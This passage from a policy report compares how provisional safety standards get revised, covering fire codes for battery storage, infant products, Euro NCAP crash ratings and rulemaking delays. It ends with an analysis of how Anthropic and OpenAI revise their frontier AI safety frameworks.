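Interim amendments can work faster. The first edition of NFPA 855 required sprinklers to deliver at least 0.3 gallons of water a minute per square foot, or 750 gallons a minute over the largest design area of 2,500 square feet. New full-scale tests suggested that this flow might not control a fire in larger lithium-ion units. Paul Hayes of American Fire Technologies proposed keeping that rate for units of up to 50 kilowatt-hours and basing the water supply for larger units on fire tests.

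The committee voted on the amendment in March 2020, seven months after NFPA issued the standard. In *NFPA 855 Proposed TIA No. 1486 Preliminary TC Ballot Results*, Caldwell (2020) reported 26 votes to 5 on the technical question and 25 to 5 on urgency, with one abstention. The amendment needed 24 votes on the technical question and 23 on urgency, so it would have failed if three supporters had changed sides.

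The opponents had a good technical point. Laboratories had tested only lithium-ion batteries, but the amendment covered every kind, including the lead-acid batteries that telephone companies and power stations have used for a century. William Cantor estimated that more than 100,000 lead-acid installations fell outside the standard's exemptions. No lead-acid battery had completed the UL 9540A test, and engineers had not agreed on how to force one into thermal runaway. The committee later accepted a similar argument in an interim amendment on home batteries, which exempted certain lead-acid and nickel-cadmium standby batteries from the test (NFPA, 2023).

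They also disagreed about urgency. Hayes described the hazard as previously unknown, while Randy Schubert of Ericsson said the fire risks had been well known when the committee finished the first edition. Mark Mirek, an insurance broker's representative who supported the technical change, abstained on urgency because he thought the committee could not declare an emergency whenever someone published a bad test result. If it did, the amendments would become a second revision process with less scrutiny than the first.

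Interim amendments can also loosen requirements. An amendment can qualify as urgent if a new edition has harmed a product without adequate technical justification. In August 2023, NFPA (2023) created separate rules for rooftop batteries of 20 kilowatt-hours or less. Owners no longer had to provide a fire-hose outlet on the roof, special stairway access or a fire detector for these batteries, but the batteries had to pass fire tests and meet the performance requirements for batteries inside homes.

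### Industry on the committee

Consensus committees give industry a large share of the votes, and more frequent revisions give it more chances to use them. NFPA (2024) lists 53 voting members on the battery committee. Sixteen represent manufacturers, 10 represent users such as power companies, and 11 are "special experts", mostly from consultancies. Only four are fire officials. If everyone votes, 14 members can block an interim amendment, so the manufacturers' representatives could do so alone.

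But their interests differ. Some sell batteries, while others sell equipment that detects or puts out fires and may gain from stricter rules. In the 2020 vote on sprinklers, the representatives of LG and Tesla supported the change. All five opponents represented users, mainly power and telephone companies, which would have had to pay for more testing. NFPA labels each member's interest, which makes these differences visible but doesn't change the balance between them.

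The workload also favours large organisations. The committee planned seven days of meetings in two cities for the second draft of the 2026 edition, and 26 task groups were working through comments, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *NFPA 855 2023 Edition* (2024).

People who apply the standards also have to keep up with revisions. NFPA's sprinkler standard, NFPA 13, has gone through more than 60 editions since 1896. *ICC and NFPA Updates that Impact Fire Sprinkler Installations* (2020), from the sprinkler trade association NFSA, reports that the committee mainly reorganised the standard in 2019 and needed a 26-page table to show installers where the old sections had gone. Installers had to learn the new layout even where the requirements were the same, so a new edition can make work for them without updating most of its requirements. For batteries, the main cost is testing. ACP calls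 the large-scale test expensive, though UL has dropped its rack test for most lithium-ion batteries in exchange.

### From a new edition to an enforceable one

Governments usually adopt a single edition of an NFPA standard, which creates a second lag that the three-year calendar cannot shorten.

A standard often becomes law in several stages. A model code, a ready-made set of building or fire rules for governments to adopt, cites a particular edition of each standard. ACP explains that the 2023 edition of NFPA 855 feeds into the 2024 model codes, which states and localities must then adopt. The 2021 model codes cite the 2019 edition of the sprinkler standard. Suppose a county adopts a 2021 code in 2023 and keeps it for six years. In 2029 its sprinkler contractors will still be following the 2019 edition, although NFPA has since published editions dated 2022 and 2025. Standards also cite particular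 editions of each other. For example, the 2023 edition of NFPA 855 requires the 2018 edition of a standard on explosion vents.

A government can skip the model code and adopt a standard directly. Hatfield Township in Pennsylvania adopted the 2023 edition of NFPA 855 on 23 August 2023, a year and 11 days after NFPA issued it. Two days later, NFPA issued its two interim amendments on home and rooftop batteries. The township had adopted the edition "as amended", which may or may not cover later amendments. But the wording clearly names the 2023 edition, so the commissioners would have to vote again to require the large-scale fire test.

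Old wording can also take on a new meaning. *Section 1207.1.5 of the California Fire Code is amended to read* (2022), a local ordinance, requires "large-scale fire testing" under NFPA 855 and UL 9540A. In 2022 that meant the older test, which had that name in the first edition of NFPA 855. NFPA stopped using the name for that test in the second edition and uses it in the third for the much harder test, so an inspector and a developer could now interpret the ordinance differently.

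Federal agencies can be slower than towns to adopt new editions. By the usual account, the agency that runs Medicare required hospitals to meet the 2000 edition of NFPA's Life Safety Code until 2016, when it moved to the 2012 edition. NFPA had published a 2015 edition by then.

Most existing equipment is exempt even when a new edition is adopted promptly. An edition of NFPA 855 does not apply to batteries that an owner installed, or got permission to install, before it took effect, unless the local authority finds an unacceptable risk. But local officials can act before the code changes. Many were asking for large-scale fire tests before NFPA required them, according to Leber's proposal.

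### Infant products: updated unless the regulator objects

Congress removed much of this second lag for cribs, high chairs and other durable infant products through section 104 of the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Standards and consumer registration of durable nursery products*. Congress named part of the law after Danny Keysar, a toddler killed by a collapsing portable crib.

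By the usual account, section 104 required the Consumer Product Safety Commission to turn private standards for these products into federal rules, and to make them stricter where that would further reduce the risk of injury. Most of the private standards come from ASTM International, whose committees include manufacturers, testing laboratories and consumer advocates. In 2011 Congress added an automatic update. When ASTM revises a standard that the Commission has adopted, it notifies the Commission. The new version becomes federal law 180 days after the notice, or on a later date the Commission chooses, unless the Commission objects within 90 days.

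Suppose ASTM notifies the Commission on 1 March that it has strengthened the test for crib slats. If the Commission does not object by 30 May, manufacturers must meet the new test from 28 August. Without this default, the old test would remain law until the Commission completed a new rulemaking, which is why OSHA kept most of its 1968 chemical limits.

The default could also let a committee weaken a standard, so Congress made it easy for the Commission to object. The Commission can reject a revision that does not improve safety and keep the existing federal rule, without having to prove that the revision would cause injuries. OSHA faces a much heavier burden when it tightens a limit.

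The protection still depends on someone at the Commission reading the revision closely within three months. If the staff are too busy, a version that weakens the standard takes effect by default. A revision that strengthens some requirements and weakens others is harder to judge. If ASTM strengthened the slat test but relaxed a limit on gaps beside the mattress, the Commission would have to decide whether the revision improved safety overall, even though the two changes might affect different kinds of accident.

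The arrangement also gives much of the initiative to the private committee, since nothing updates automatically unless ASTM revises its standard. Outsiders have less chance to influence a revision than in a full rulemaking, and a small manufacturer may have to pay for new tests each time. These drawbacks are easier to accept for cribs than they might be for a whole industry's ventilation systems, because a crib maker can usually change a design without rebuilding its factory.

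### Crash ratings that get harder

Euro NCAP crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings of up to five stars. A manufacturer may sell a car with a poor rating as long as the car meets the legal minimum. Euro NCAP reviews its tests every few years and usually raises the score a car needs for each star, according to The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*. It now plans updates every three years.

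Euro NCAP (2025) called its 2026 changes the largest since it introduced the overall rating in 2009. The new rating follows the sequence of a crash in four stages.

| Stage | Examples of what changed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Safe driving | Top scores require continuous tracking of the driver's eyes and head. Cars gain credit for physical buttons and for detecting signs of alcohol or drugs |
| Crash avoidance | More tests involve motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians in towns. Cars gain credit for reducing the danger when a driver presses the wrong pedal |
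| Crash protection | Crash tests, sled tests and simulations cover a wider range of ages and body sizes |
| Post-crash safety | Electric door handles must still work. Automatic emergency calls must report how many people are in the car |

Each stage of the Euro NCAP rating is worth 100 points. Occupant monitoring accounts for 30 of the safe driving points, and frontal collisions account for 60 of the crash avoidance points, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*. A car must reach a minimum score in every stage to earn a given number of stars, so a manufacturer cannot make up for poor emergency braking with an excellent body structure.

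Euro NCAP keeps the five-star label while changing what a car must do to earn it. A rating normally stays valid for six or seven years, so a buyer in 2026 may see two five-star cars, one of which passed much easier tests.

By the usual account, Swedish researchers who studied real crashes found that people in cars with more Euro NCAP stars were less likely to suffer serious or fatal injuries. Comparing the two cars in the same collision partly controls for how violent the crash was, but better-rated cars may also be newer or heavier, which can itself protect their occupants. Researchers also need several years of crash data to have enough deaths and serious injuries to compare. By then Euro NCAP has usually changed its tests, so such studies are better evidence for its general approach than for its latest protocol.

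### Why a rating can move faster than a law

Cars that fail a legal minimum standard cannot be sold, so a regulator must be sure that manufacturers can meet it, and a company can challenge it in court. Euro NCAP faces neither constraint. If half of new cars fail to earn five stars under a new protocol, manufacturers can still sell them while improving the design.

Euro NCAP can therefore reward qualities that are hard to define in law. Since 2026 its scores have depended partly on how smoothly and intuitively lane-keeping systems behave in ordinary driving. A regulator such as NHTSA, whose standards must be objective, would have trouble defending a pass mark for smoothness.

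The rating can also build on an existing law. Since 2022, the EU has required new types of car to have *intelligent speed assistance*, which helps drivers keep to the speed limit. Euro NCAP now checks on public roads whether these systems show the correct limit, according to *Euro NCAP* (2026) by ETSC, a European road-safety group.

But a rating works only if buyers care about it or manufacturers fear bad publicity. It can't remove the worst cars from sale, and it does little to protect pedestrians from cars whose buyers ignored it. The American seat standard, by contrast, applied to every car but required almost nothing.

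### Designs tuned to the test

Once a test is published, manufacturers know what to design for, and a product can then do well in the laboratory without being much safer in use. UL 9540A had a related problem, since a battery could do well on the test and still burn after a water or coolant leak.

Euro NCAP acknowledged that drivers had criticised some driver-assistance systems for annoying warnings and intrusive interventions. A system that scores well on a test track saves nobody if the driver switches it off. Euro NCAP has responded by also judging some systems in real driving and by widening the range of test situations, so that a design that works only in one standard scenario scores lower.

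Regular revision makes it less profitable to tune a car narrowly to the tests, since a car designed that way for the 2026 tests may lose stars in 2029. It also gives manufacturers less time to recover the cost of meeting each set of tests. A longer interval would be cheaper but give manufacturers more time to exploit whatever the tests leave out.

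## Why some provisional standards were revised and others were not

The revision lags for ten requirements from the industries described above range from two years to more than 57.

| Requirement | Adopted | First substantive change | Lag | Direction | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-back strength, US cars | February 1967 | None by July 2024 | Over 57 years | None | None |
| Roof strength, US cars | December 1971 | May 2009 | 37 years | Stricter | Mandate from Congress, with an upgrade already under way |
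| US workplace chemical limits | May 1971 | None that lasted, for 95 per cent of limits, by 2014 | At least 43 years | None | None |
| "No hands in dies" rule, power presses | May 1971 | December 1974 | 3.5 years | Looser, with some stricter safeguards added | Employers' petitions |
| First coal dust limit | 1969 | Within 3 years | Up to 3 years | Stricter | Schedule in the statute |
| Interim reactor cooling criteria | June 1971 | January 1974 | 2.5 years | Stricter | Hearing, new research and disputed licences |
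| Permanent reactor cooling limits | January 1974 | None so far | Over 52 years | None | None |
| EN 954-1, machine controls | 1996 | 2006 | 10 years | Stricter | Known gaps and newer technology |
| Speed limit for automated lane keeping | June 2020 | June 2022 | 2 years | Wider permission | Proposal from Germany |
| Single-cell fire test in NFPA 855 | August 2019 | September 2025 | 6 years | Stricter | Battery fires, through a scheduled edition |

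The table leaves out infant products and Euro NCAP ratings, which are systems for updating many requirements at once. The chemicals entry leaves out the 1989 revision, which a court annulled.

For six of the ten requirements, there is enough evidence from the time of adoption to apply the three tests of weakness.

| Requirement | Did existing products or plants already comply? | Did it fall short of the hazard as people then understood it? | Was it weaker than its draft or source? |
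|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-back strength | Yes, by a wide margin | Yes | Probably not |
| Roof strength | Not all | Unclear | Yes, in four details |
| Chemical limits | Unclear | Yes, for some carcinogens | No |
| Power presses | No | No | No, OSHA made advice compulsory |
| Interim cooling criteria | Licensed plants did, by calculation | Partly | It had no public draft |
| Automated lane keeping | No car yet had approval | No, within its narrow scope | Narrower, but not clearly weaker |

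Weak standards lasted at least as long before revision as strong ones. The seat standard failed two of the tests and has lasted longest, while the press rule failed none and lost its main requirement within four years. Companies have little reason to object to a weak standard, and the people it fails to protect are usually less organised than the companies.

### Five explanations for lock-in

The chemical limits are the best evidence that a first standard can be easier to adopt than to revise. OSHA adopted them through a shortcut that it could not use to tighten them. But the agency removed the press rule in three and a half years without the shortcut. Procedure also explains little about the roof standard. The Congressional Research Service's *Issues with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2017) notes that revisions must follow the same federal procedure as new standards, so NHTSA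 faced no additional procedural requirements when revising it.

Revising the seat standard was harder in practice than writing it, because the officials who wrote it in 1967 could copy a test from SAE, while their successors had to develop a better one. *Emerging Science, Adaptive Regulation, and the Problem of Rulemaking Ruts* (2008) argues that agencies face predictable institutional obstacles when they try to update rules as science changes, and that reformers should tackle these obstacles as well as fund more research.

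Another explanation is that nobody had a duty to revise. The seat standard fits this explanation, since no law required anyone to improve it after January 1968. Most of the delay on roofs, chemicals and the permanent cooling limits also came while the responsible agency had no deadline. However, the UN forum raised the speed limit for automated lane keeping in two years without any duty to do so. The wording of a duty also matters. Congress ordered a stronger roof standard in 2005 and got one. In 2021 it ordered only a request for information on seats, and NHTSA's notice proposed no figure for seat strength.

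If every product already passes a standard, manufacturers have no reason to ask for a change, and regulators learn little about what a stricter requirement would cost. This explanation fits the seat standard well but not the roof standard, whose strength figure stayed the same for 37 years even though the standard made carmakers redesign the true hardtop.

NHTSA has often blamed the lack of an agreed test when it left a standard unrevised, and for seats that explanation is plausible. But it had no agreed dynamic test for roofs either when it doubled the required force in 2009 using the old test. The battery committee required a large-scale fire test before it had a method to cite. Without an agreed test, it is hard to replace a standard with a better kind, but a regulator can still raise the figure in the existing one.

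The last explanation is opposition from the companies affected. Ford and General Motors resisted stronger seats, which fits this explanation. European machine builders also resisted the successor to EN 954-1, but they only delayed it. Opposition does not fully explain the chemical limits either, because employers and unions both wanted to update them but could not agree on how.

The four fastest changes in the table suggest a simpler pattern. In three of them, companies had something to gain from a new rule:

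- Carmakers wanted an automated system that worked outside traffic jams.
- Companies that used power presses wanted to avoid buying automatic feeders.
- Owners of nuclear plants wanted licences that would survive a lawsuit, even if the new cooling limits were stricter.

In the fourth case, coal dust, Congress had already written the change into law. No agency had to decide, without outside pressure, to put a greater burden on an industry. The same pattern helps explain why the cooling limits changed quickly in 1974 but not after the plants' licences were secure. Ten cases are too few to prove the pattern, especially since several explanations apply to most of them.

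### Six devices that may speed revision

An expiry date eventually got machine builders to stop using EN 954-1, but the expiry date on the roof-test option changed almost nothing because few carmakers had used that option. Expiry dates are also risky because, if the replacement is late, regulators must either leave a gap in the rules or extend the old standard. They are likely to extend it, as they did with EN 954-1.

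Scheduled tightening worked for coal dust because Congress set both the date and the figure, but it stopped working when the schedule ran out. The 1966 car safety law set a second deadline but no figures, and the deadline passed without any change to the required seat strength.

Default adoption keeps the law on infant products up to date with private standards, but it can adopt only what a private committee has written. A law that automatically adopted each new edition of UL's battery test would have adopted the same mistaken assumption five times. The 1991 default for infection from contaminated blood avoided this problem because it applied to a proposal that OSHA itself had written.

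An open hearing probably helped tighten the reactor cooling criteria, but OSHA also held a hearing on power presses and then removed the rule. Each side can argue its case at a hearing, so the resulting standard can as easily be weaker as stronger.

Funded research is often necessary for revising a standard, but it is rarely enough. The 1974 cooling limits rested on experiments with zirconium, and ISO could not have set its contact limits for robots without the tests on volunteers in Mainz. But later NRC research exposed weaknesses in the cooling limits and has not yet led to new limits. Research on seats also gave the agency that regulates them a reason to wait, because each study raised questions for the next one.

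How quickly a narrow standard is widened depends on whether it gives permission or imposes a duty. The UN forum took two years to widen its permission for automated lane keeping, while NHTSA took 18 years after the first petition to extend the roof standard from cars to some light trucks. Companies press regulators to widen permissions, but the pressure to widen a duty usually comes from advocates with fewer resources. A regulator that starts with a narrow duty therefore has a greater need for a timetable for extending it.

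### Mashaw and Harfst on car safety

Many American legal scholars say that rulemaking has become "ossified", meaning so slow and burdensome that agencies cannot make the rules they need. Much of the argument began with NHTSA. Mashaw and Harfst extend their 1990 history of the agency in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), using court decisions, statutes and NHTSA's own evaluations.

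Between 1968 and 1978, courts decided ten challenges to NHTSA's rules, and the agency lost six. Judges wanted evidence that a technology worked in real use, which NHTSA could hardly supply when the rule was meant to make carmakers introduce that technology. The agency did much better in court when it ordered recalls of defective cars, including in a case against Ford over seat backs, so it shifted its effort toward recalls. By NHTSA's own account, no major new standard took effect for passenger cars between 1974 and 1986. From 1978, new internal procedures also gave lawyers and policy analysts more control over rulemaking and safety engineers less.

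NHTSA became more active again in the 2000s, after Congress ordered it to write specific rules. Mashaw and Harfst argue that it now mostly requires technology that manufacturers already fit or plan to fit. Electronic stability control, for example, became standard equipment on one make in 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service, but NHTSA did not require it in all new light vehicles until the 2012 model year. Even then, only 22 per cent of light vehicles on the road had it.

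This history helps explain why NHTSA abandoned its first seat proposal in 1979, although the agency gave other reasons at the time. It does not explain why NHTSA later kept the same minimum seat strength, when most seats had become much stronger than the standard required. A higher minimum would have been the kind of rule that Mashaw and Harfst say the agency prefers.

Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, disputed their account before a Senate subcommittee in 2013. He said that NHTSA had continued to issue a substantial body of rules and that recalls had not increased after its defeats in court. But by his own count, the agency's final rule documents fell from an average of 49 a year in its first decade to 19 in its second. Mashaw and Harfst reply that a count of documents does not measure what the rules require. NHTSA could show a more than negligible effect on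 the cost or weight of passenger cars for only nine of 59 standards. Their point is fair, but this figure does not prove that the other 50 had no effect, because the agency never collected data on many of them.

### Statistical tests of slow rulemaking

In a 1992 article, the law professor Thomas McGarity turned the argument into a general theory. He wrote that courts, presidents and Congress had each added demands since the late 1970s that made rulemaking slower and more expensive. The article became the standard reference, although much of the evidence for the theory came from case studies.

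In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) studied a large set of rules that the US Department of the Interior had proposed or adopted through public notice and comment, and compared those from 1950 to 1975 with those from 1976 to 1990. If the thesis was right, the department should have issued fewer rules after 1975, taken longer over them, abandoned more proposals and relied more on informal guidance. Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for a serious or widespread problem was mixed and fairly weak, and that agencies could still issue historically large numbers of rules relatively quickly.

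An earlier study by the same researchers covered the whole federal government from 1983 to 2006. It compared proposals that needed extra steps, such as White House review, with proposals that did not. The extra steps did not significantly lengthen the time from proposal to final rule.

Yackee and Yackee also cite William Jordan, who followed 61 rules that one federal appeals court sent back to agencies between 1985 and 1995. Jordan found that in all but five cases, the agency could recover at least part of what it had lost. OSHA's chemical limits were not among the 61, because a different court struck them down.

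These findings are good evidence against the idea that federal rulemaking in general has stalled, but much weaker evidence about difficult safety standards. In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, Pierce (2012) replied that nothing in the Interior Department study contradicted the theory. According to a summary of his article by the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the study had no useful data on "economically significant" rules, the ones with the largest costs and benefits, and every study of such rules has found strong evidence of ossification. If a department issues a hundred routine rules in a year and takes fifteen years to issue one costly rule, its average time per rule will still be short.

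Another limitation of the government-wide study is that it measured time from the published proposal, although much of the delay comes earlier. *Strategic Rulemaking Disclosure* (2016) cites research by William West on 42 rules, whose proposals took an average of more than four years to develop. The government-wide study's method would not have counted OSHA's first 29 years of work on silica, or its abandoned work on seven other chemicals.

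Some delay may also do more good than harm. *Optimal Ossification* argues that people can lose confidence in law that changes too quickly, and that a slow procedure can make an agency's commitments more credible. A factory owner is more willing to invest in new ventilation if the limit is unlikely to change again within two years. This argument supports keeping a sound requirement stable, but it does little to justify keeping one that the agency itself considers unsafe.

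### How often agencies revise their rules

*Dynamic Rulemaking* (2017), by Wagner, West and colleagues including McGarity, provides the best evidence against widespread lock-in. It traced 183 rules, mostly adopted since the mid-1970s, from OSHA, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The agencies had revised 73 per cent of the rules at least once and had made 462 revisions in all.

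| Programme | Rules | Revised at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, toxic air pollution | 81 | 67 | 83% |
| EPA, chemical testing | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| OSHA, workplace safety and health | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| FCC, broadcasting | 41 | 23 | 56% |

Wagner and colleagues count as a revision any published final rule that modifies, adds to or retracts part of an earlier one. Many of these revisions would not end the revision lag as defined here. About a fifth of OSHA's revisions were stays, which temporarily suspend a requirement, and about as many were corrections. The label "correction" is not a reliable guide to a change's importance. One correction replaced "of" with "or" in a table, while another, on concrete work, changed "should" to "shall", which apparently turned advice into a legal requirement. Only a third of all the revisions went through formal notice and comment.

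The study also leaves out the OSHA standards most relevant to lock-in. It covers final rules issued since the mid-1970s, so a standard that OSHA adopted in 1971 appears only if the agency later revised it. OSHA never changed most of its 1971 chemical limits, so they are missing. The 55 per cent figure for OSHA therefore describes the rules it wrote or revised later, not its provisional standards.

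Required reviews appear to cause only a minority of revisions. Since 1980 a federal law has required agencies to review, every ten years, rules that significantly affect many small businesses, and successive presidents have ordered reviews of their own. Yet Wagner and colleagues found that these reviews led to fewer than 1 per cent of the revisions they studied. Even in the air pollution programme, where Congress requires EPA to review its standards at least every eight years, those reviews led to only a minority of the changes.

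For most revisions, the agency named no outside party as the cause. When it did, the most common outside cause was an interest group that had filed a petition or made an informal request. Court decisions were less common but prompted some of the larger changes. A series of workplace disasters led OSHA to revise its rules on concrete and masonry construction. The researchers relied on the agencies' published explanations, so they probably missed some political pressure.

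EPA revised every one of its chemical-testing rules, mostly through agreements with the manufacturers that had to do the tests. This fits the industrial cases, where standards changed quickly when companies needed them to. But frequent revision is not always a good sign. EPA revised one testing rule five times in six years without public comment. Each change looked minor, but together they appeared significant. EPA often published only the new wording, without explaining what it replaced or why.

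### Interim final rules

Interim final rules, which take effect before the agency takes comments, are the closest thing in federal law to a provisional standard. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) studied the wider group of rules that agencies issue without first proposing them. Wagner and colleagues cite its finding that agencies issued about 35 per cent of major rules and 44 per cent of other rules this way from 2003 to 2010. Agencies therefore routinely skip the proposal, although the law treats doing so as an exception.

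GAO reportedly also checked whether agencies followed up on major rules they had issued without first proposing them. Agencies had invited comments on 77 such rules in its sample. For 26 of them, about a third, they neither issued a follow-up rule nor otherwise responded to the comments. The figures cover every kind of federal rule, including payments and benefits, so the rate for safety standards could be higher or lower. Some of the 26 may also have needed no change, but the agencies gave the public no sign that they had reconsidered them.

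The interim form can also make later changes harder to see. Almost all the interim final rules that Wagner and colleagues found revised EPA's chemical-testing rules to record changes the agency had already agreed with manufacturers. In that programme, the interim label did not mean that a fuller version would follow.

### The successes that nobody studies

Famous failures are over-represented among the industrial cases. Standards for seats, roofs and chemical limits attracted petitions, lawsuits and critical reports because people thought they had failed, and those documents make them easy to study. A committee that quietly replaces a poor technical specification after three years leaves far less material.

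Researchers' choice of which standards to write about can badly distort the apparent failure rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that regulators issue 100 provisional standards, revise 80 within ten years and neglect the other 20. If researchers write about half of the neglected standards but only one in 20 of the revised ones, they will describe ten failures and four successes. A reader would conclude that about 70 per cent of provisional standards fail, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

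Besides the notorious seat standard, the first American car standards included standards for steering columns that give way in a crash and for stronger door locks. According to NHTSA figures reported by Mashaw and Harfst, technologies associated with these two standards saved 2,634 and 1,396 lives, respectively, in 2002. Manufacturers had begun to introduce both technologies before they were required, so some of those people would have survived without the standards. Still, a hurried standard based on existing practice can do a great deal of good if that practice is good and some cars lack it.

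Selection bias is less of a concern with the chemical limits. OSHA adopted about 400 of them on the same day, and its figure of 95 per cent unchanged covers all of its limits, not just the well-known ones. But they are not 400 independent cases, because OSHA adopted them under one law and one court decision reversed the main attempt to update them. They show what can happen to a whole group of standards when revision is hard, but not how common such conditions are.

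None of the broader studies measures how often provisional safety standards fail. Yackee and Yackee studied one department, and Wagner and colleagues chose whole programmes instead of sampling at random. A better study would start with a complete list of standards that regulators labelled initial or interim when adopting them, draw a random sample, and follow each requirement until it changed or the study ended. Until someone does this, we can learn more from the industrial cases about how revision fails, including revision of AI standards, than about how often it fails.

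## Safety frameworks written by AI companies

AI companies write some of their own safety standards and can revise them without a hearing, a comment period or a court's approval. A *frontier safety framework* is a company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities in its most advanced models to the safeguards it will apply. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed in December 2023. Both companies call their framework a "living document", so both are provisional standards.

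### How a framework works

A framework describes a *capability threshold*, something a model might be able to do that would make it dangerous. The company tests its models for this capability and must apply certain safeguards if one reaches the threshold.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a model's ability to help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The safeguards include *classifiers*, separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, and it protects the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) from theft.

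OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. In computer security, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains.

It is hard to tell when a model has reached a threshold, because a poor test result may only mean that the testers prompted it badly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold. It concluded 25 days later that Astra had. An AI company usually sets the threshold, chooses the test, interprets the result and pays for the safeguards. American carmakers also certify their own products, but the federal regulator, NHTSA, writes the test.

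### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The table lists one change from each version. "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of stricter safeguards that Anthropic applies to its more capable models.

| Version | Date | Days since the last | One change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | | First version | |
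| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | Full tests due after six months of improvements to a trained model, up from three | Loosened |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | New threshold for helping moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction | Tightened |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | ASL-3 security need not stop any sophisticated insider. Before, it excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state | Loosened |
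| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Unconditional pledge not to proceed without adequate safeguards removed | Dropped |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | "Doubling" in the threshold for automated research refers to AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Clarified |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can require an outside review of a risk report | Tightened |
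| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Complete risk reports go to at least 200 employees, not to all staff with regular clearance | Loosened |

The average interval between versions was 128 days, but most of these versions were small amendments. The first full rewrite came after 13 months and the second 16 months later. By the usual release dates, Anthropic released six increasingly strong models from Claude 3 in March 2024 to Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, or one every four to five months. Two came out under version 1 of the policy and four under version 2. Anthropic therefore amends its policy about as often as it releases a major model, but rewrites it much less often.

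Several versions tightened some requirements and loosened others, so counting the rows would be a poor way to judge the overall direction. Version 2.0, for example, added a threshold for models that can greatly speed up AI research. It also stopped automatically requiring stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help, as version 1.0 had, and instead called for more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it no longer thought this ability, at the level it had first considered, called for ASL-3.

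Anthropic had also found it hard to follow version 1.0 to the letter. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses in the first year:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced a placeholder test of autonomy without updating the policy.
- It left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.
- In one area, its tests were not designed to show a required safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

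Anthropic responded to three of the four lapses partly by changing the policy. It doubled the testing interval from three months to six, removed the ambiguity about placeholder tests and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates. Anthropic said the lapses posed minimal risk and that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. That is reasonable, and outsiders know about the lapses only because the company published them. But a factory that missed an OSHA deadline by three days could not extend its own deadline by three months.

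### The dropped pledge

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". The promise did not depend on what other companies did. It was Anthropic's main commitment from 2023 and lasted 29 months.

Version 3.0 replaced the pledge with promises that depend on competitors. Version 3.4 retains these promises, which apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it.

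| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
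| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither of the first two promises requires a delay if one competitor has a similar model and poor safeguards, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and cannot say that every competitor is safe. Commercial pressure to compromise on safety would probably be strongest in that situation. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

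Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to society depends on all developers. It argued that if one paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. It also said it could not yet specify in detail which safeguards future models would need, and that its earlier lists of required controls had been too rigid. Anthropic (2026) said in the announcement that it had learned a great deal about the policy's "benefits and its shortcomings" in over two years.

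In place of the pledge, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months and maintain a *Frontier Safety Roadmap* of public goals. Anthropic describes the goals as "not hard commitments" but says it will grade its progress openly. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed one of the goals in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to find ways around its own classifiers for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme.

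GovAI welcomed the reports and the roadmap, though it noted that they still rely largely on the company's self-reporting. It argued that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, was more critical. His list, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, included the loss of the pledge, Anthropic's huge spending on computing power and its use of AI to speed up AI research. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, replied with examples of sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying a model called Mythos, filtering biological requests aggressively and supporting a California safety law. His examples are evidence that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices for safety, but they don't replace a promise to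 do so.

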